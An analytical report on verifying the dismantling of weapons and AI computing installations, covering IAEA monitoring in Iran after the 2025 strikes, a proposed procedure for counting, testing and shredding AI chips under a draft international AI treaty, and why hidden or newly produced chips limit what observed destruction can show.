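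When inspectors regain access, they can count only the stock they find. To complete their account, they also need to know what the owner made, moved and scrapped while they were away. They can narrow their estimates by interviewing staff and tracing purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, much as UNSCOM used Iraq's purchases of growth medium. But the owner wrote most of the workshop records, knows what gap in the account those records need to fill, and could falsify them to fit. Intact camera recordings would be far better evidence, which is why the IAEA accepted a temporary arrangement that let Iran keep the recordings.

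Grossi described the same difficulty in a statement to his board, quoted by Crisis Group, which studies conflicts. He expected that any future baseline in Iran would take a long time to establish and would still be uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer monitoring remained limited.

### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The destruction was on a larger scale than any Iranian government had agreed to, but no observers were present. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

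The IAEA's last figures are for the day the bombing started, when Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. By an IAEA yardstick, the whole stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. About 44 kilograms would therefore be enough for one.

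Suppose inspectors return and recover 390 kilograms. The other 51 might have leaked out as gas, or be under rubble or in another building. Inspectors could search the damaged halls and take samples, but after an explosion it may be impossible to measure the losses accurately enough to rule out that enough material for a bomb is missing.

The agency has watched the sites through commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images could not show whether the vehicles carried any of it away. Iran said that the attacks had hit a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA cancelled its planned visit to that plant in June 2025 and does not know exactly where it is.

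Attempts to restore access have repeatedly failed. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, then agreed on new inspection procedures with Grossi in Cairo that September. It ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped its work. Its inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June but not to the bombed sites. In September the board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council.

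In mid-November 2026, Grossi told the board that Bushehr was still the only place his inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), so inspectors had missed about 17 checks by then. The United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi's view that there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met.

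According to the same report, Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. That is reassuring about known buildings, but new centrifuges could come from workshops the agency has not been able to inspect since February 2021, more than four years before the strikes.

### Settling the terms of the watch

The INF Treaty set a single period of 13 years for inspections and reduced the number of visits over time. The Iran deal limited the number of centrifuges at Natanz for ten years, but provided for monitoring the production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. The longer periods make sense because an unrecorded batch of rotors or ore could supply a secret plant years later. In principle, monitoring should continue for as long as the owner could replace the item faster than the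 other parties could respond. For centrifuges, that could mean indefinitely, which few owners would accept.

Cost is usually a poor reason to stop monitoring early. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its extra monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, far less than the cost of a war. But €4.6 million of that came from outside its regular budget, and as of August 2025 governments had pledged enough only until the end of January 2026. The parties to a 20-year agreement should secure its funding at the start.

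The drafters also have to decide what to watch. Votkinsk was a good choice because every SS-20 assembled there had to leave through a gate and was too large to smuggle out in a van. Centrifuge parts are small, and Iran moved the Karaj work to another site after the attack, so inspectors must track the parts and the machines that make them. If they watch only the old site, a replacement could be built elsewhere, as happened at Mardyck. For computing hardware, the drafters have to decide how to monitor the factories that make new AI chips.

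Finally, the parties should plan for the possibility that the owner will expel the observers, as North Korea did in 2009. They can send camera recordings and seal data out of the country as they are made, so that inspectors still have them after an expulsion. They can also put valuable items beyond the owner's reach. Iran could reinstall centrifuges it had stored at home, but it had to enrich new uranium to replace the 11 tonnes it had shipped abroad.

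The agreement should also say how long an owner may refuse access before it counts as a breach, and what the penalty is. The Iran deal let a single party restore UN sanctions without a new Security Council vote, which was an unusually strong penalty. Britain, France and Germany used it in September 2025, and the inspectors still did not get back in. Once a penalty has failed, the other side has only as long to respond as the owner needs to rebuild, which depends on how thorough the dismantling was. If a response would take a year to organise and the owner could restore the weapons in three months, the drafters should have asked for more destruction and less storage.

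## Removing a large computing installation under observation

No agreement has required a state or a company to dismantle a computing installation in front of observers, and none appears to be close. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating. The two leaders met again that week and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these reports mentions giving up hardware. Lee and Hedlin,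 in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

Anyone designing such a removal therefore has to work from drafts and older treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest draft rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and monitors chips through a Coalition Technical Body.

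### What is in the building

An AI chip is a package a few centimetres across. One or two large pieces of silicon, called logic dies, do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them supply the data. The package sits on a circuit board inside a server, along with ordinary processors, storage drives and network cards. A rack in one common NVIDIA design, the GB200 NVL72, holds 18 flat servers, called trays, with four AI chips each. Switches in the rack let all 72 chips work as one machine. The rack weighs more than a tonne, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

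Optical fibres and more switches connect the racks to one another. Pumps and chillers carry away the heat, and a substation supplies the electricity, with batteries and diesel generators as backup.

The chips are the hardest part to replace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins logic to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Racks, pumps and cables come from many suppliers. A large transformer may take years to arrive, but steelworks use the same kind, so the owner has other ways to get one.

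If the owner can't obtain new chips, wrecking the cooling plant adds nothing to the time needed to restore the installation, as with the demolition of the tower at Yongbyon. But if the owner can buy chips next month, the empty building and its power supply may be the most valuable things left. The agreement therefore has to specify what happens to the building, and the right choice depends on how well the parties control the chip supply.

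### Power off, move or destroy

Switching the chips off is the quickest remedy. Inspectors can watch staff open and lock the circuit breakers, then use electricity meters and thermal cameras to check that nothing is running. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. The MIRI draft requires shutdown whenever other checks cannot show that the hardware complies with the rules, with inspectors or an approved mechanism continually confirming that it stays off.

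Restarting the site might take only days and cost almost nothing compared with buying new chips, so shutting it down offers protection only while the observers stay. They also have to guard against theft, since chips are as easy to remove from a rack that is switched off as from one that is running.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests a compulsory storage period as an alternative to watching chips being destroyed, on the grounds that the chips would be unusable or obsolete by the end. But chips become obsolete because better ones replace them. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better chips and allow limits on production, so stored chips would stay valuable for much longer under that agreement.

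Moving chips to a monitored site lets people keep using them for permitted work. MIRI prefers this remedy, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in only one of the eight proposals they compared. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues argue that concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, which is true while the inspectors are there or another state is willing to act. If the host expels the inspectors, it has a large installation ready to use. The draft would leave each country's chips on its own territory, whereas Iran had to send most of its enriched uranium abroad. Moving chips to a third country would give more protection, but few owners would agree.

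Destroyed chips don't need to be guarded. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen the time a country needed to break out of the agreement, because it would first have to build up chip production, which is slow and hard to hide. They still doubt that this clearly justifies the cost, since they think monitoring would work. Their judgement is reasonable if inspectors can stay for decades. Given the history of inspections in North Korea and Iran, a negotiator might think that less likely and ask for more destruction.

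### Article V of the MIRI draft

Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity or more chip memory than 16 H100s. A cluster here means chips that share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at a realistic speed, they would take about a week to do enough training to be monitored under the draft and two years to do enough to be banned.

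Each chip in a 72-chip rack is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so one rack holds more than 11 times the threshold, and seven chips are enough to exceed it.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it would update at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they connect to each other, and their serial numbers "where available". That wording is too weak for an agreement that depends on telling one chip from another. An annex could require inspectors to attach their own tag to any chip that lacks a serial number.

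Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could locate the largest data centres within weeks, but admit that building enough room for chips held elsewhere could take longer. They suggest an alternative timetable that gives sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents ten days, then gives sites above 10,000 another 30. They recognise that a staged timetable also gives a state longer to hide its smaller clusters.

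A country would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders. The Coalition Technical Body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the country could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. An owner who wanted to divert chips might start a small fire as a pretext, so the annex should at least require sealed containers and a camera record for emergency moves.

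Article V also counts broken and surplus chips as working until the coalition certifies that they have been destroyed. If 5% of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 failed each year and the owner could scrap them unobserved, it could report 5,000 failures a year and keep any chips that still worked. For the same reason, the draft forbids destroying any AI chip without oversight. Iraq's secret demolitions in 1991 would have breached such a rule, whatever the motive. Nobody may salvage or resell components without permission.

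The draft calls for "CTB-approved methods" of destroying chips and a destruction certificate, but leaves the details of how to destroy them to an annex that nobody has written. It requires inspectors to be present without specifying what they need to see.

Notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, apparently an earlier version of the 2025 paper, list benefits of concentrating chips, including that they would be easier to destroy if a country persisted in breaking the treaty. The 2025 paper uses "disable" instead of "destroy".

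### A removal procedure

The nine steps below are original to this reference. They combine Article V with the INF and chemical weapons rules and with an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which proposes "elimination facilities" where chips would be destroyed in front of inspectors and cameras.

1. The owner declares everything on the site at a single hour. The list gives each chip's serial number and position, and includes spares and chips away for repair. The owner also hands over a floor plan and its purchase and repair records, so that inspectors can compare the stock with what it bought.
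2. The owner freezes the stock. No AI chip enters or leaves, and failed chips go into a sealed cage. Inspectors watch the gates and install cameras in the chip halls.
3. Inspectors count the racks, trays and chips, and search rooms that supposedly contain none. Colleagues watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips from a room awaiting inspection to one already searched.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and test whether they are genuine, while the site still has power.
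5. The owner's staff move customers' work elsewhere and deal with the stored data. They then cut the mains, battery and generator supplies to the racks, and inspectors lock the breakers.
6. Staff take out the trays. Inspectors scan each chip's number, seal the trays in containers and stay with them until destruction. Bringing a shredder to the site avoids a journey by road.
7. Workers destroy the chips and their memory in front of inspectors, one batch at a time, starting with the most powerful cluster.
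8. Both sides sign a certificate for each batch, listing the serial numbers, the tests and the method. The final certificate covers only this site and says so.
9. Inspectors return at short notice for as long as the building has enough power and cooling to house a new installation. A sealed meter at the substation can show them when to come.

The gate in step two is harder to guard than the one at Votkinsk, because an AI chip fits in a rucksack, while an SS-20 needed a railway car. Guards would have to check people and bags as well as lorries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible and says existing fences and cameras should be enough if both sides can monitor them. That may underestimate how difficult the searches would be.

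The floor plan matters because a data centre has many locked rooms full of equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking that data centres have no hidden rooms where an owner could keep undeclared clusters. Inspectors can compare the plan with the building's outside dimensions and trace the large cables and coolant pipes. If the declared racks should draw 150 megawatts and the site draws 170, inspectors should find out what is using the other 20.

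If the agreement is mainly about training, the owner can also disconnect the fastest links between racks during the freeze. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. The owner could therefore keep serving customers while inspectors counted, but could not easily use the last weeks for another large training run.

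### Telling a chip from a dummy

Inspectors can't rely on labels in step four. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges over the alleged diversion of American-assembled AI servers to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the compliance team at the manufacturer, Super Micro, counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers shortly before a government inspection.

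One defendant pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Another has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not charged. Even if a jury rejects the allegations, the method would fool an inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers.

A chip can also identify itself electronically with a secret key stored in its circuits. But MIRI's *Summary* of the work on verification warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. A state that could do that might also use the key to make another device identify itself as that chip.

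The work a chip does is much harder to fake. Inspectors can disconnect a tray from the network, fill each chip's memory with random numbers they have brought, and time a long calculation whose result they can check. A dummy will return no result, and a cheaper chip will return it late or run out of memory. An X-ray of the package is a useful second test because it shows the dies and memory stacks, but a dead chip can look the same as a working one.

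NVIDIA sells its chips to thousands of customers, so inspectors would learn nothing from examining one closely that they could not learn by buying one. Inspections of these chips do not need the information barriers that warhead inspections require. Some companies design chips for their own use and would want more protection.

Missing chips are easier to detect in a timed test of a single rack than in one of the whole site, because losing one chip in 72 removes 1.4% of the rack's capacity. Testing every chip at once, by closing the outside connections and giving the whole site one large timed problem, would be convenient and would catch an owner who had replaced a third of the chips. But if only 16 of 100,000 were missing, the others could make up the lost capacity by running 0.016% faster, and ordinary variation would hide that.

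### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose the owner declares 100,000 chips in racks of 72. They need 1,389 racks and draw about 167 megawatts. Inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted chip. The sampling formula used earlier for munitions gives the number of chips they must test. The last column assumes each inspector can test 20 chips a day.

| False chips among 100,000 | Chips to test | Inspector-days of testing |
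|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 15 |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 148 |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 850 |
| 7 | about 34,800 | 1,740 |

Sixteen false chips would matter under Article V if each replaced an H100. Chips from 72-chip racks are more powerful, so seven missing ones would be enough to build an illegal cluster, and inspectors would have to test more than a third of the site's chips to be confident of catching the substitution. Demanding this much testing at a site with 100,000 chips makes little sense if the same country could have lost track of thousands elsewhere. I would settle for the testing in the second row at most sites and use the remaining inspectors to look for undeclared sites.

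Inspectors have to draw individual chips at random rather than whole racks. Opening one rack gives access to 72 chips, but the chance of finding a false chip by testing whole racks depends on where the owner put the false ones. If 16 false chips are in 16 different racks, testing about 237 racks gives a 95% chance of finding one. If all 16 are in the same rack, inspectors must test about 1,320 racks for the same chance. Placement doesn't affect a random sample of individual chips, though drawing 2,950 chips this way means opening roughly 1,230 of the 1,389 racks.

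Besides testing, inspectors must count the racks and watch their removal. Suppose an inspector can count 10 racks a day, and the owner can remove and shred 40 racks a day while 12 inspectors watch. Counting then takes 139 inspector-days, and the 35 days of removal take 420. With the 148 inspector-days of testing in the second row, the total is about 710. The stricter standard in the third row doubles the total to about 1,400, or 47 working days for a team of 30.

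Nobody seems to have published measured rates for this kind of work, so a trial on a few racks could change these totals a great deal. If each inspector tested only five chips a day, 2,950 chips would take 590 inspector-days. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites an IAEA estimate that checking the stock at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or 70 to 140 inspector-days. Dismantling one very large data centre would need perhaps five to ten times as much work, but it would only have to be done once.

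### What should be left of a chip

Rules for secure destruction already exist, but most are meant to make data unreadable. The US National Security Agency, for example, requires classified solid-state drives to be ground into particles of about 2 millimetres. An observer at a data centre also needs to know that nobody can compute with the remains.

Coarser pieces would be enough to make the logic dies useless, because nobody can rejoin the wiring of a die that has snapped in half. The memory is a greater concern, because each stack is only about a centimetre across and could fall through a coarse shredder in one piece. A factory would have trouble reusing such a stack, but high-bandwidth memory is scarce enough that someone might try. Drilling through the middle of the package may also miss the memory. If the circuits are burned out with a high voltage, an inspector cannot confirm the damage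 by eye.

A reasonable standard would allow no fragment of a chip package more than 5 millimetres across, about half the width of a memory stack. Inspectors could sieve a sample from each batch and examine whatever stayed in the sieve. The owner could then send the fragments to a smelter to recover the copper and gold, which would also remove any remaining doubt that the chips were destroyed. Five millimetres is only a starting point. Before putting a figure in the annex, the parties should ask a good electronics laboratory to try to get anything in the shredded waste working again.

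The standard should cover spare chips and loose memory, and perhaps the specialised switches that connect the chips in a rack. Ordinary processors, steel frames and pumps can go to other users. Storage drives need separate treatment because of the data on them.

Inspectors cannot identify a chip from its fragments, so they have to identify it before it enters the shredder. Weighing the waste would do little to show whether any chips were missing. If 100,000 boards weigh a kilogram each, including 100 grams for the chip package, a 1% error in the total weight is one tonne, the weight of 10,000 packages. It is better for an inspector to see the package on each board, scan its number and keep it in view until it drops into the machine.

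### Protecting data and layout

The main secrets in a data centre are the data stored there and how the owner uses the machines. The drives may hold the weights of an unreleased AI model, customers' medical records or military files. The memory attached to the chips loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so shutting down the racks before anyone opens them protects the data in that memory.

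The owner could remove the drives under observation before the trays leave the hall, much as missile owners removed the warheads under the INF Treaty. Inspectors would check that each item was a drive and not an AI chip, but would not read its contents. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data from monitored training sites. If the agreement also requires the owner to delete a model, destroying these drives will not prove that it has done so, because the owner could have copied the model elsewhere without removing any hardware.

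Destroying all the drives immediately could destroy logs that show when chips arrived, failed or left, and inspectors may need those logs to explain a discrepancy. The two sides can instead seal any drives that may hold such logs in a safe on the site until they have signed the final certificate.

The layout can be sensitive too. The number of fast links between racks may reveal how a company trains its models, and a plan of the power supply would help a saboteur. Article V would require the connections to be registered, so somebody outside the company would have to know them. Managed access can limit what else inspectors learn. The host can cover customers' names, keep visitors to fixed routes and point the cameras at the chips instead of the screens. Inspectors should use equipment that never connects to the owner's network.

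Military and intelligence data centres will be the hardest cases. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. That may be tolerable for monitoring, but I don't see how it could work for destruction, since somebody has to look at the chips. The owner could bring the trays out of the secret building and let inspectors test and destroy them next door. This would keep the building secret, but inspectors would not know how many trays were still inside.

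### The cost to civilian users

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips would cost $3.1 billion, and newer chips would cost more. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which would require it to pay the owners. An agreement between states should settle compensation early, because an unpaid company would have a strong reason to hide its best machines.

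Removing an installation also affects its customers. The same site may run a chatbot, screen X-rays for hospitals and predict the weather. If its 100,000 chips would otherwise rent for $2 an hour each, switching them all off costs $4.8 million a day in lost rent, not counting the value of the work that customers were using them for. Customers can move if they have notice and another data centre has room. If several countries are dismantling installations at the same time, room may be scarce everywhere, and the hospitals may be outbid for it.

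Inspection also interrupts the use of chips that will return to service at a monitored site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* conservatively assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. By that estimate, testing 2,950 chips would use up the equivalent of three days of the site's computing, and testing 17,000 would use up 17 days.

Many data centres also contain servers that have nothing to do with AI. Cutting the main power supply would shut these down too, which could disrupt a company's payroll or a city's emergency call system. The MIRI draft asks countries to avoid mixing the two kinds of hardware in declared facilities, although its notes say that separating them may cause more trouble than it saves. At a mixed site, staff should cut the power rack by rack. This takes longer, and the inspectors then have to check that every server still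 running is unrelated to AI, as the owner claims.

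## What observed removal cannot show about computing capacity

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He thinks they could enforce this deal fairly easily, because it is easy to check that a chip has been destroyed but hard to check that nobody is using it to build more capable AI. He accepts that a well-run broader agreement would probably be better, because people could keep using the chips for safety research and ordinary business.

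Inspectors can verify the destruction of declared chips well by testing, scanning and shredding each one. But they can't tell what fraction of its chips a country has destroyed unless they know how many it had. Greenblatt's deal assumes that each side has a good idea of the other's total number of chips, which he thinks is achievable but not trivial.

### What a hidden 5% does to the result

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, declares 95,000 and agrees to destroy 90% of those it has declared. Inspectors watch it destroy 85,500. It keeps 9,500 declared chips and the 5,000 it left out, so it has 14,500 rather than the 10,000 it would have had after a full declaration. If the agreement requires it to destroy half instead, the country destroys 47,500 and has 52,500 left rather than 50,000.

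The general rule is

share left = 1 − f × (1 − u)

where f is the fraction of the declared chips that the country destroys and u is the undeclared fraction of its whole stock. An honest country would have 1 − f left, so hiding chips adds f × u.

| Share of declared chips destroyed | Left if 1 chip in 100 is undeclared | Left if 5 are undeclared | Left if 33 are undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 52.5 | 66.5 |
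| 90% | 10.9 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 33.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 33 |

A reply to Greenblatt's post calculates 15% for the 90% case, adding the 10% that the country may keep to the 5% that nobody counted. For a country that has 100 chips and declares 95, the exact total depends on the assumed wording of the agreement. If the country must destroy 90% of its declared chips, it may keep 9.5 of them and ends up with 14.5. If it may keep ten chips, it destroys 85 and ends up with 15. The wording makes little difference here, because the excess in both cases is the five chips that no inspector saw.

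Suppose a government hides five of every 100 chips it owns and declares the other 95. If inspectors watch it destroy half of the declared chips, it keeps 52.5% of its total, which is close enough for a rival that wants to halve its capacity. A rival that wants to remove 99% of that capacity has a bigger problem. Even after 99% of the declared chips are destroyed, about 6% of the total remains, and most of that is the hidden chips.

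Cheating also changes the balance between the two countries. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing capacity. The United States declares all of its stock, China declares only two thirds, and both destroy 90% of what they declare. The American lead then falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1.

### How well each side knows the other's total

Greenblatt guesses that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock of chips to within 5%. He doesn't expect either country to start actively hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should exist.

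Even an estimate accurate to within 5% leaves room for cheating. Suppose the owner has 100 chips and a rival estimates 95. The owner could declare 90.5, which is still within the margin of error, and hide the other 9.5. After destroying 90% of the declared chips, it would have almost 19 left. But the owner wouldn't know whether the estimate was too high or too low, so a cautious owner would hide fewer.

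According to the reply to his post, governments are unlikely to do much better than independent researchers within the next few years, and two public estimates of the Chinese firm Huawei's chip output in 2025 differ by 50%. Other figures for that year are further apart. A US official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Saleem reports in *Mizuho* that an analyst at Mizuho bank expected Huawei to sell more than 700,000.

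The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) treats 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. It can't be double the highest estimate if Mizuho's figure counts the same thing. The Wire China places 800,000 at the high end of several estimates. Some of the disagreement may come from the unit, because Huawei's 910C chip joins two dies in one package, so counting dies gives twice the number that counting packages does.

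Smuggling adds more uncertainty. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI made one estimate by adjusting the cases in indictments and news reports for exaggeration and undetected smuggling, and another by multiplying the likely number of Chinese resellers by the volume each one handles. The two medians were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but the combined 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By Epoch AI's figures, China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million more, so its total could be anywhere from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

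Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them. But if it chose to leave them out of its declaration, the United States would have few sales records to check the declaration against, and a 90% cut in declared chips would leave China with about 40% of its total stock.

American chips are better documented, but the reply to Greenblatt notes that China might reasonably distrust production records that American manufacturers wrote and handed over. Public data are too incomplete to resolve those doubts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems worldwide and estimates that it covers only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity.

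Greenblatt's 5% therefore looks optimistic on the public evidence, at least for China. It would become more realistic if both governments started collecting production and sales records before anyone had a reason to falsify them, which he and the reply both recommend.

### Finding small sites

An owner that leaves chips off its declaration has to keep them somewhere. Scher and colleagues' draft Article V would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring, and they estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table adds their training times and target dates for registration, and the power the chips alone would draw at 700 watts each.

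| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Power for the chips | Time to complete a banned training run | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 70 megawatts | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |

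The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 working at a realistic rate performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100 of them need about 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months. For every cluster size except the largest, the target date falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The timetable is sensible, but it allows no time for delays in the search.

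A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually takes up a lot of land, has its own substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Its power lines are visible even in commercial satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting other places with a similar power supply, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. For sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents, they rate satellite images as only somewhat useful and electricity monitoring as useless.

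Better hardware makes small computing sites harder to find. With NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, 1,000 H100-equivalents take up only six racks and need less than 700 kilowatts, so an ordinary commercial building could hold them. If a treaty defines small sites by computing capacity, those sites will need less space and power every few years.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on human sources and records to find sites that satellites can't identify. Inspectors would follow sales records, question technicians, monitor the repair trade and protect whistleblowers. Even a secret state project needs builders and electricians, and one of them may reveal it. These methods should work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but less well when the government is helping to hide them.

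A single site with 100 chips is probably too small to matter, at least while dangerous AI takes far more training than 100 chips can do in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. By that test, 50 such sites are a serious problem even if inspectors have shredded millions of chips elsewhere.

### New chips and rented ones

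Observers who watch chips being destroyed cannot tell how many new ones will be delivered later. In January 2026 the US government adopted a rule that allows case-by-case exports to China of chips up to the performance of NVIDIA's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same rate. If China had two million H100-equivalents and destroyed 1.8 million of them, a million H200s would replace more than half of the lost capacity.

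China could also make its own chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei got all that capacity, it could make tens of millions of AI dies a year. The Council on Foreign Relations is much more sceptical, arguing that export controls on equipment have left Huawei struggling and that even four million chips in 2027 would provide only about 2% of the computing power of NVIDIA's output that year.

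If the sceptics are right, China would have more to fear from an agreement that destroyed chips but left the factories running. IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI capacity as China in 2026. If both countries destroyed 90% of their stock on the same day, the United States would recover much sooner.

The obvious remedy is to monitor the chip factories. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would track chips from fabrication through memory, packaging and assembly until they reached a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would require the consent of every country on the agreement's executive council. This is portal monitoring applied to objects much smaller than an SS-20 missile. It could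 work because there are few advanced plants, and inspectors who track a chip from the factory don't have to search for it later.

A country can also rent computing capacity abroad without importing any chips. Epoch AI's estimates exclude computing that Chinese customers rent from data centres in other countries. American rules generally permit such rentals, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. A country could therefore destroy every AI chip on its territory in front of inspectors and still train models in data centres abroad.

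Each party to the draft agreement must register clusters within its own jurisdiction, so the agreement would not cover chips in a country that had not joined, much as the INF Treaty did not cover the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. Drafters could instead limit the computing that a country's companies and agencies may use anywhere, and bring the states that host large data centres into the agreement. A cloud provider knows who pays for the computing, although that customer may be a front for someone else.

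Foreign hosting can complicate the physical count too. Epoch AI cites a report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China or in storage, or the gap may exist only in the records. Megaspeed has data centres in Malaysia. If Malaysia invited inspectors to watch it dismantle them, an accurate count of the processors there would not explain the difference.

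### Training on scattered chips

Training needs fast links between chips, so chips in different buildings may sit idle much of the time, waiting for data from one another, and the same number of chips would then do less work. How much less depends on training methods that researchers are still improving.

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they train together, wherever they are, or if their servers are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. A separate cap on memory is meant to prevent training across scattered chips, and owners may not rotate chips among sites to avoid inspection.

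These rules define what is legal but don't help anyone find the sites. The draft leaves groups of 16 H100s or fewer outside the monitored facilities, and about 63 such groups have the same raw capacity as a 1,000-chip cluster. The best protection is probably that scattering chips involves more purchases, more buildings and more people who know about them. Training also takes longer on scattered chips, which gives the other side more time to notice.

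### Models and methods survive the hardware

Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the models its owner trained there, because the owner may have kept copies of their weights elsewhere. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had already received more training than their draft would allow. The developers of many of these models have published the weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

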